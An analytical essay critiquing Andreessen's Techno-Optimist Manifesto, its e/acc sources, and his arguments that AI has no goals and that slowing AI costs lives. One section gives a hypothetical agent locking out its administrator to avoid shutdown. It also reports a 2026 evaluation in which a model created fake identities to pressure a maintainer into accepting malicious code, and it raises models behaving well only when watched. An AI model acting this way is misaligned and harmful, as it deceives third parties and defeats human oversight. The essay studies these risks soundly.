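# The list of enemies in Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the replies to it

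## The manifesto, its list of enemies and its debt to effective accelerationism

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts. Most parts are strings of one-line statements that begin "We believe", and the last lists 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. He argues that technology and free markets have made people rich, that artificial intelligence will make them much richer, and that people should therefore build it as fast as they can. A part headed "The Enemy" lists what he thinks stands in the way.

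Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 and later co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started a16z, which invests in software, cryptocurrency, biotechnology and AI companies. The firm also put $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The manifesto's web page carries a16z's standard notice that posts give the views of the individual and not of the firm.

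Most of Andreessen's reasoning about AI risk is in an earlier essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023. He argues there, for example, that AI has no goals and so cannot turn on people. The manifesto contains hardly any such reasoning. The phrase "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) appears in it once, at the head of the list of enemies.

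### From growth to AI

Andreessen starts by claiming that "everything good is downstream of growth". A society that stops growing, he thinks, falls into zero-sum quarrels and eventually dies. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources run into limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. This resembles the standard growth model, in which a country cannot raise output per head for ever by accumulating capital, and only productivity keeps incomes rising in the long run. No growth model, however, implies his opening claim that everything good comes from growth.

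Andreessen then defends markets, arguing, as the economist Friedrich Hayek did, that prices carry information no central planner could collect. He adds that high prices attract entrepreneurs who hope to profit. He also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate is a fair argument against the view that inventors keep most of the gains. But it describes how the benefits of innovation were shared on average, so it can't show whether a particular technology does more harm than good.

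Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other without limit until most goods cost next to nothing, and he imagines a population of 50 billion or more spreading to other planets. In his view, anything that slows AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

Early in the manifesto, in the part on technology, Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. His examples include starvation and the Green Revolution, darkness and electric light, and pandemics and vaccines. In each, people survived the problem and then fixed it. The claim matters to the dispute over AI, where some people worry about extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to fix the problem, so the examples are not evidence either way about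 that case.

### The twelve names and the "Our enemy is" lines

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) appeared the next day and regretted the turn from medicine and car crashes to "a literal enemies list". There are really two lists. In the first, Andreessen writes that society has undergone a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades", directed "against technology and against life", under twelve names. He defines none of them. In his order, and with their usual meanings, they are:

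| Name in the manifesto | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects |
| sustainability | Meeting present needs without using up what later generations will need |
| ESG | Environmental, social and governance criteria by which investors judge companies alongside their finances |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Seventeen goals for 2030 that the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015, on matters from poverty to climate |
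| social responsibility | The view that companies owe society something beyond profit and obedience to the law |
| stakeholder capitalism | The view that managers should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders |
| Precautionary Principle | A family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it |
| trust and safety | The work of online platforms on abuse, fraud, illegal content and other harmful use |
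| tech ethics | The study of moral questions that technology raises, such as privacy and bias, and attempts to act on the answers |
| risk management | Finding, measuring and reducing possible losses, a routine job in banks and engineering firms |
| de-growth | A planned cut in production and consumption in rich countries, mainly for ecological reasons |
| the limits of growth | The thesis that a finite planet will bring growth to an end, familiar from the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* |

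Andreessen adds that the campaign is based on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism", but he does not say which ones. A separate and serious objection is that these twelve things may not belong together at all.

The second list is a series of thirteen lines that begin "Our enemy is". The first enemy is stagnation. Others include statism and central planning, bureaucracy, regulatory capture and monopolies, decayed institutions, the "ivory tower", speech control, and "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". Andreessen spends four sentences on the precautionary principle, calling it "deeply immoral" and claiming that its purpose was to stop civilian nuclear power. The series ends with Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, a contented creature who wants comfort and no danger. De-growth and the precautionary principle are on both lists. Existential risk, trust and safety and tech ethics are only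 on the first, so a reader who holds one of those views has to guess which later charge applies to it. Some of the charges would be odd to bring against critics of AI companies, many of whom dislike monopolies and regulatory capture as much as Andreessen does.

"Our enemies are not bad people", Andreessen writes near the top of this part, "but rather bad ideas". By the end, he says that people captured by these zombie ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a grudge that the weak turn into a morality. Andreessen describes it as a mix of "resentment, bitterness, and rage". The two claims are compatible, since decent people can have resentful values, but the diagnosis undoes much of the courtesy because it gives his allies a reason to discount an objection before they have heard it. He also promises to explain to these people "that their fears are unwarranted". For AI, readers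 have to turn to the June essay for that explanation.

### What effective accelerationism held

The list of patron saints opens with three Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and @PessimistsArc, but only because it is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters. The first two belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk.

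According to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 and later conceded that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, an AI chip start-up. Extropic had raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Asparouhova identifies bayeslord only by pseudonym.

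*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of bullet points on Jezos's newsletter from July 2022, is the nearest thing e/acc has to a founding argument. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. The Notes conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On this view, life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy does it on a larger scale still, by moving resources towards whatever firms make the most of them. The Notes therefore call capitalism itself "a form of intelligence".

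The case against regulation rests on a theorem from evolutionary biology. Ronald Fisher showed, in the version the Notes use, that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

d(average fitness)/dt ∝ Var(fitness)

If every member of a population does equally well, selection cannot change the average. Regulation makes firms and products more alike, the argument goes, so it lowers variance and slows adaptation. But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at leaving offspring, and the theorem concerns only the part of the variation that offspring inherit. Even if the theorem applied to companies, it would show only that whatever spreads best will spread faster, not that the winners are good for anyone else. People who fear a race between AI companies make roughly this objection.

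The Notes describe e/acc's goal as following the "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity", the limit of this process of adaptation. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some members, including Jezos, are post-humanists who think that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. One reader replied under the Notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The story is a good reply because a physical tendency, even a real one, is no reason to help it along.

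Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) took the idea literally and concluded that the aim of e/acc is "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". That fits Jezos's post-humanism better than it fits the movement as a whole. The New Atlantis reports that bayeslord got tired of hearing that e/acc opposed work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and called such work valuable "reliability engineering". At the same time, bayeslord wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

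### What Andreessen took from it, and what he changed

Andreessen already knew these people when he named them patron saints. In early March 2023 he joined Jezos, bayeslord and others for a live audio discussion on Twitter. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a rough, hand-typed transcript of it (pmarca is Andreessen's handle). In the discussion, Andreessen described himself as an un-ironic accelerationist and asked the founders whether that made him e/acc. He said most accelerationists, left or right, want to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more growth because fifty years of stagnation had soured politics. Jezos told him he had it exactly right.

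Much of "The Enemy" already appears in that conversation. Andreessen complained that the precautionary principle gives moral credit to people who obstruct progress, and brought up Nietzsche on slave morality. He compared intellectuals in San Francisco and Oxford who want to plan civilisation's path with the communist intelligentsia, which may be the best clue to what "derived from Communism" means in the manifesto. Bayeslord explained that e/acc grew partly out of alarm at the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In a paraphrase that bayeslord admitted was loose, the paper's remedy for dangerous technology was a world government with a global panopticon. The e/acc founders therefore associated "existential risk" with a proposal for total surveillance. This partly explains why Andreessen could put the phrase first in his list of enemies without feeling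 a need to argue the point.

In the manifesto, Andreessen endorses "accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Other lines resemble the Notes, such as his description of the market as "a form of intelligence" and his statement that techno-optimists believe in "embracing variance". Both texts stress ever greater energy use, although Andreessen leaves out the thermodynamics and bases his argument on living standards.

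Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine", for technology and markets driving each other upward, to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that he opened a famous talk there by announcing that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth. The word "machine" may come as much from e/acc, since Jezos used the full phrase repeatedly in the March discussion. Mother Jones describes Land's own theme as capitalism accelerating the world towards a destruction that he welcomed, and reports his later turn against democracy and towards a form of eugenics. *The no-human future* (2026), a philosopher's essay that the aggregator QOSHE carried that June, also sets Land apart from the "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a weapon, and says he had glimpsed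 "something much darker".

In the transcript on diyhpl.us, Andreessen summarized Land as saying that the machine has its own goals, intelligence and momentum, that nobody can stop it, and that it has enslaved mankind. He added that he was no expert and did not know whether Land would still say so. Seven months later, in the manifesto, Andreessen adopted the phrase but reversed its meaning: "The techno-capital machine works for us. All the machines work for us." People "will always be the masters of technology". He also departs from Jezos, who considers clinging to the human form a parochial mistake. Andreessen wants tens of billions more human beings and calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

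This reversal is probably the manifesto's most important move for the argument over AI safety. Land and the AI safety researchers agree on very little, but both take seriously the idea that a powerful optimising process might have goals that are not ours. Land was content to see this happen, while the researchers want to prevent it. Andreessen denies that it can happen but gives no argument for this in the manifesto. Elsewhere he concedes that machines take choices away from people, and replies that material abundance more than makes up for it. That may be so, but the concession sits awkwardly with his claim that people will always be the masters of technology.

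It is hard to say how much of e/acc is left in 2026. It was most prominent in 2023, when investors such as Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their online profiles and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against the outlook by name. After Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, a few technology executives invoked it to welcome deregulation. On 1 January 2026, a16z reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's October 2023 conversation, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the heading "Perennial".

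The wider label "accelerationist" has lasted. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) describes accelerationists and "doomers" blaming each other in May 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, said only law could prevent extinction and put some of the blame on the accelerationists. Andreessen answered that preachers of "an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, which is harsher language than in the manifesto, where he called its enemies "not bad people".

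### Marinetti, the saints and the critics

In the section "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place", the *Manifesto of Futurism*, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. Marinetti wrote that there is no beauty except in struggle and no masterpiece without aggression, and that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen keeps nearly all of this but replaces poetry with technology: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He does not name Marinetti there, but includes him in his list of patron saints. A decade after the futurist manifesto, Marinetti co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto*, the early platform of Mussolini's movement.

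Critics seized on Andreessen's use of Marinetti. Vice put it in a headline, *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto*. Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) linked the quotation to a vision of a race of technologically augmented supermen. The word "supermen" is Andreessen's, and it was a strange heading to put above a passage from Marinetti, but under it he recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams.

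In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell calls the manifesto an "apostolic credo" and counts 113 uses of "we believe". Hayek used the phrase "religion of the engineers" to mock the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who planned a religion of scientific progress under a "Council of Newton". Farrell's joke is that Andreessen has made Hayek a prophet of much the same thing. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Progress is good*, Farrell calls the creed "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists" because it assures them that profit and progress always go together. Farrell also criticises the AI safety movement. In *AI's big rift is like a religious schism*, an essay for The Economist, he treats its adherents as a terrified rival sect.

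The historian Adam Tooze also read the refrain as a statement of faith. He called the manifesto's outlook an American "faith-based view of history", in the line of Whig history (the past as a steady climb to the present), and thought it represented the narrow interests of venture capitalists. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein argued that "reactionary futurism" is "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because so much contempt for society will turn people against growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

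Klein's claim is a forecast about politics, and whether it is right doesn't depend on Marinetti. Most of the other criticism is about where the manifesto's ideas came from, which is weak evidence about whether they are true. If slowing AI leads to deaths, it does so regardless of who is on the list of saints. The manifesto's creed-like tone doesn't settle the matter either, since people recite true things as well as false ones.

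But the sources of the manifesto's ideas are still worth knowing. They are fair evidence of Andreessen's values. He echoes Marinetti on violence and struggle, so readers may reasonably ask who would be harmed by the "leaps into the unknown" he praises. The sources also show where to look for a missing step in his argument. He took the idea of the techno-capital machine from Nick Land, who thought it would destroy the people who made it, and readers who know this will want to see an argument that it won't.

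Andreessen made his list of saints easier to criticise by offering it "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", because the saints then serve as his evidence. But their views support different conclusions. They include Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for bringing climate change into economics and favours a carbon tax, and Bertrand Russell, who in 1955 drafted a public appeal, signed by Albert Einstein, warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

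## The argument that AI has no goals and cannot turn on people

The manifesto names existential risk as an enemy without arguing against it. Near the start, Andreessen complains that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares", now as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator, but he comes no closer to an argument. In his June essay for a16z, he gives two reasons for dismissing the risk. He thinks AI cannot want to kill anyone because it cannot want anything, and that the people who fear it cannot say what would prove them wrong.

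### The category error

A category error is the mistake of crediting something with a property that things of its kind cannot have, as a child might who asked what Tuesday weighs. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". His argument takes up a couple of short paragraphs and goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a computer program "like any other". People build it, own it and control it.
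2. Animals evolved to fight for survival. AI did not.
3. AI is not alive, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".
4. Only living things have wants or goals.
5. So AI has no goals, and the fear that it will choose to kill us is a "superstitious handwave".

Andreessen writes that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". This argument assumes that only living things have goals, a premise he never states. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from a fellow technology investor, suggested entering Andreessen's sentence for a prize for the most questionable assumptions in the fewest words.

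The claim about control combines a fact, that companies own AI systems, with a forecast, that they will go on controlling them. The forecast is in dispute, so Andreessen can't use it as a premise. Later in the same essay, he compares AI to air and says that only totalitarian oppression could stop it from spreading. He means that no government can decide who has AI, not that a given copy will disobey its user, but this still fits poorly with the claim that people have the technology under control.

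His point about evolution is better. Animals avoid death because the ones that didn't left fewer descendants. No language model has been through that process, and films tend to give robots a survival instinct without explaining where it came from. But training and markets also keep what works and drop the rest. AI companies train models by rewarding success, and customers then choose among the results. Andreessen himself says in the manifesto that markets make "natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas". These pressures don't obviously produce a fear of death, but they favour systems that get things done, which turns out to be enough to cause trouble.

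### Goals without life

Safety researchers mostly agree with Andreessen that AI is not alive, and they don't expect it to hate anybody. Yudkowsky had answered the argument before the June essay appeared. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Aaronson's *Book Review* explains that the journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his book about Yudkowsky's circle from this line.

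Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), give a fuller version in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*. They say an AI "wants" something, whether or not it has feelings, if it reliably steers the world towards a certain sort of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. By this definition a chess program wants to win, though it steers only what happens on the board. Most chess players would say that the computer is after their queen, and this isn't a category error.

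For example, suppose a company has a software agent look after its website and scores the agent on the share of time the site is online. Every week an administrator takes the site down for an hour of maintenance, which limits the agent's score to 167 of 168 hours, or about 99.4%. The agent can get 100% if it changes the administrator's password. A program that searches for the plan with the highest score will lock the administrator out if it can find that plan and carry it out. Staying on is useful for nearly any task, so a program can resist being switched off without fearing it. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

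The company should take points off for locking people out, and in this case that would probably work. But someone would also have to anticipate every other shortcut, or notice the bad ones in time to correct them. Engineers do this routinely with systems whose mistakes do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system so capable that people would have no chance to correct its first serious mistake, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether such a system is likely.

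The example also assumes that the agent pursues the score its makers chose, but it may pursue something else. Soares and the political scientist Yascha Mounk have discussed the book's premise that AI is "grown rather than built". Engineers choose the training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well by that measure. Nobody can yet examine those numbers and list everything the model will pursue. Soares discussed the usual analogy, evolution, with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

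This analogy is weaker than its users sometimes suggest, because an AI company can test a model and retrain it if it dislikes the results, whereas nobody supervised evolution. But it does show that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that pursues another. Andreessen's description of AI as "math – code – computers" leaves out this possibility, because it suggests that someone deliberately programmed every behaviour.

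The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a more careful version of this objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), published on Computational Complexity. He has "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questions Yudkowsky and Soares's prior step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. He has a point, since such talk can mislead. People who think of evolution as wanting better eyes will make bad predictions about evolution, and people who think of a language model as wanting to escape may do no better. But whether the talk misleads depends on how well it predicts, and we can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. We have to observe what language models do to find out whether the same approach works for them, because the nature of computers doesn't settle the question in advance.

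### A toaster and a takeoff

Andreessen also describes AI as far more powerful than the toaster he compares it to. Later in the a16z essay, he writes that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how people let it operate may matter more than anything ever has. In the manifesto, he expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand our abilities "to unimagined heights", and says that we are "literally making sand think". Fortune (2023) reported him saying in June, the month of the essay, that AI might be the most powerful technology anyone has invented, but was still just "a technical development" that responds to prompts.

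Andreessen could consistently hold that AI will be enormously capable and have no goals of its own, because a system's power doesn't determine its motives. Safety researchers themselves insist on this distinction, since they think a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver", however, and a library doesn't solve problems. To develop a drug or run a factory, a system has to make plans, notice when they fail and try something else. That is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting. If AI becomes what Andreessen predicts, it will also want things in this sense, and saying "it's not alive" doesn't help predict what it will aim at.

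Andreessen's best answer is that people will choose the goals. In both texts he talks about augmentation at least as much as about autonomous machines. The June essay presents AI as a way to "profoundly augment human intelligence", and the manifesto declares that techno-optimists believe in "Augmented Intelligence just as much as" artificial intelligence. On this view, AI makes doctors better at their work by supplying options, but the doctors still decide, so nobody needs to worry about what the AI would do if left to itself.

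This describes much of how people use AI, and it fit especially well in mid-2023, when most users typed a question into a chatbot and read the reply. But it is a claim about how people will arrange their work, and they may arrange it differently. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own, are valuable because nobody has to approve each step. A manager who signs off on work that an agent finishes faster than anyone can read it is only formally in charge. Competition pushes firms in this direction, and Andreessen usually believes competition is powerful. In the June essay he considers AI that replaces all existing human labour, and welcomes it as a route to "a material utopia". He thinks entrepreneurs would then hire people and AI for new work. Perhaps they would, but in such an economy people would no longer make the decisions with machines merely helping.

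### "What would falsify the hypothesis?"

Andreessen's second argument is that fear of AI is "non-scientific". He asks its proponents what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This is a serious complaint, and others have repeated it since. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares from the AI start-up Mechanize, objects that they rely on parables and never present a theory that data could refute. Nobody can test human extinction by experiment. There is also a danger of counting all evidence on one side, by treating an AI's misbehavior as confirmation of the fear and its good behavior as possible pretense. People who reason like this should have to say beforehand what would change their minds.

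But the demand applies to Andreessen as well. He writes that there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's, and in the manifesto he writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". No observation available in 2023 could have refuted either forecast. People also can't always wait for test results before making a decision. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Nobody dismissed the worry as unscientific on the grounds that the only direct test would have been fatal. The physicists had well-tested physics to calculate with, but researchers have no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave, so confident predictions of doom and of safety look equally shaky.

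Andreessen's two arguments also conflict. If it is a category error to say that an AI has a goal, no experiment could show that one does, so it makes no sense to ask for a test. If he does want a test, he has to define "goal" as something a tester can observe, such as steering towards an outcome around obstacles. Then it is no longer absurd to say that an AI has a goal, and researchers can test whether it does.

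The forecast of extinction can't be tested directly, but it depends on smaller claims that can be. In 2023 researchers were already studying questions such as whether AI agents ever pursue a task by unauthorised means, whether they deceive people when it helps, and whether this behaviour becomes more or less common as they become more capable. By 2026 researchers had better answers, but unwelcome ones.

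### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine assessment of hacking skills in late July 2026 when some of the AI agents it was testing began acting against real people and organisations. According to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, this all happened in a single evaluation that asked the agents to solve one cyber security challenge. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with internet access for the agents and the filters that normally block cyber misuse turned off.

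The institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. A maintainer normally has to approve changes to such a project, so the model created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The institute says no harm resulted.

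An innocent explanation for behaviour like this is that the model thought everything was part of an exercise. Other cases give this some support. Anthropic had already examined four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cyber evaluations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did have access. A model that does damage in those circumstances may have believed what it was told.

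The institute gave the agents internet access on purpose in the July incident, so a configuration mistake did not cause it. Mythos 5 may still have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Anthropic left this case out of its review of the other four but said it planned to assess the July transcripts too. If the model did make that mistake, its conduct was less sinister but not much safer, because a system that confuses the real world with an exercise can do unintended damage.

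The attack is difficult to reconcile with the claim that "AI doesn't have goals". The model was working towards a result, needed a person's approval, and invented people to get round that obstacle. The maintainer would have had the same problem whether or not we call this pursuing a goal. A defender of Andreessen could fairly point out that people set the task, opened the internet connection and switched off the filters, but nobody at the institute asked for the attack and nobody at Anthropic intended it.

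The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that people had given it, and there is no sign that it had a lasting ambition of its own. The attack failed, and five of the seven models did nothing similar. Anthropic also searched for similar cases when it reviewed the four earlier incidents. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged and found nothing else as bad. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to become far more capable, pursue harmful goals more persistently, and do so despite people who by then would have had many warnings. Each of those might happen, but one hacking exercise can't show how likely they are.

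A later test without any attacks would not settle much by itself either. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might behave well when they suspect they are being watched. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the attack rate alone does not distinguish them. Mechanize and Andreessen complain about this kind of problem, where good behaviour fails to reassure, but researchers can investigate this case, for example by making tests harder to recognise and seeing whether the attacks return.

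### What Andreessen said in 2026

Andreessen's main interviews on AI in the first half of 2026, all before the July test, show little change in his conclusion. On 5 January his firm, a16z, reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from the same month as the June essay, and in the 2026 description still called fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the long-term effects of AI would be overwhelmingly positive. According to the summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026) in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he described AI more as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation" than as a replacement for people, which restates his augmentation argument of 2023.

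Andreessen's emphasis has since shifted. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a conversation from April, he discussed coding agents and AI that improves itself, which have little in common with the toaster to which he had compared AI. He also argued that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of eight billion people is messy and adopts things slowly. At the end of June he spoke to Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In that conversation, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), named after the slang term for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional: regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure.

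The argument about pace is better than the one about toasters, because it doesn't depend on what a machine can or can't be. Hospitals, schools and courts take years to change how they work, and if AI spreads slowly, people will have more time to find and fix its faults. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's "intelligence takeoff". It also concerns adoption, and an agent already connected to the internet can act before eight billion people adopt it, just as the maintainer of the open-source project had not adopted Mythos 5 at all.

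## The argument that slowing AI costs lives

Even if Andreessen is wrong about whether AI can have goals, he could be right that people should build it quickly, because delay may also kill people. His manifesto lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

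Andreessen forecasts that people will die because AI is delayed, and he makes a moral judgement about those who delay it. The forecast is plausible, and some of his critics accept it, but the moral judgement is much weaker.

### Delay and murder

People delay cures all the time, and hardly anyone considers them murderers for it. Drug regulators make companies spend years on trials, and some patients die waiting for a drug that turns out to work. The $400 million that a16z put into the purchase of Twitter could have paid for medical research. If a death counted as murder whenever somebody's choice postponed the cure, the regulators and a16z's partners would be murderers, and so would a cancer researcher who takes a long holiday.

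A defender of Andreessen could reply that slowing AI is worse than failing to help because it stops somebody else from helping, just as holding back a lifeguard is worse than staying on the beach. But the harm a rescuer would do to others also matters. Police who stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd do not murder the patient inside, and safety advocates think AI companies are putting the public in similar danger. They may be wrong, but that is a dispute about how dangerous AI is, and calling a slowdown "murder" doesn't settle it.

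The murder accusation also applies to releasing AI that might kill people. Fortune asked about the lives that AI might end. If causing deaths on average counts as murder, then releasing an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing 82 million people. Andreessen thinks the chance is far below 1%, but he has to argue for that before making the accusation.

Fortune also doubted that anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of "fighting a strawman". They are partly right, because people who call for a pause mostly want to stop companies from building ever more capable general-purpose models and would still allow a program that predicts protein shapes. But Andreessen expects many of the cures to come from general intelligence, and a pause would postpone any cure that only a more capable general model could find.

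### Six million lives against extinction

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs about 6 million lives, which is a terrible price. Extinction, however, would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive:

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

Delaying AI by a year saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 4.93%.

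This calculation assumes that only people now alive count, that all their lives count equally, and that delay does lower the risk. Changing the first two assumptions, or the share of deaths that AI prevents, moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 percentage points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.7 points |
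| AI prevents a hundredth of deaths | 0.007 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and we count years of life: 10 gained by each person saved, 40 lost by each person killed | 0.02 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and we also count ten future people for each person alive | 0.007 points |

Even the highest figure is below one percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay on every row, because the research would lower the risk by a full percentage point. If they thought the risk was one in a million, they should reject the delay on every row, since research could lower the risk by one in a million at most.

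The assumption that delay lowers the risk is the hardest to defend. If researchers use the extra year to make AI safer, they could easily lower the risk by 0.07 points. But if a law slows only the careful companies while careless ones carry on, the delay may raise the risk, and the six million deaths would bring no benefit. The six million figure may also be too high. Andreessen argued in 2026 that institutions often slow progress, and where hospitals and regulators are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI delays cures by less than a year.

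### How much risk Jones and Bostrom would accept

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for what AI might give them. In his simpler model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that the risk figure is "completely made up". It is worth running the AI a little longer as long as

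annual extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a person's yearly consumption. For an average American, the multiple is about 6, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

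How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as economists often assume (a "risk aversion" of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. And if the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is already more than the growth rate.

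Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble that may also improve health. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises this only to 7.1%, because the benefit a person can get from consumption has an upper limit. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years rather than 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%.

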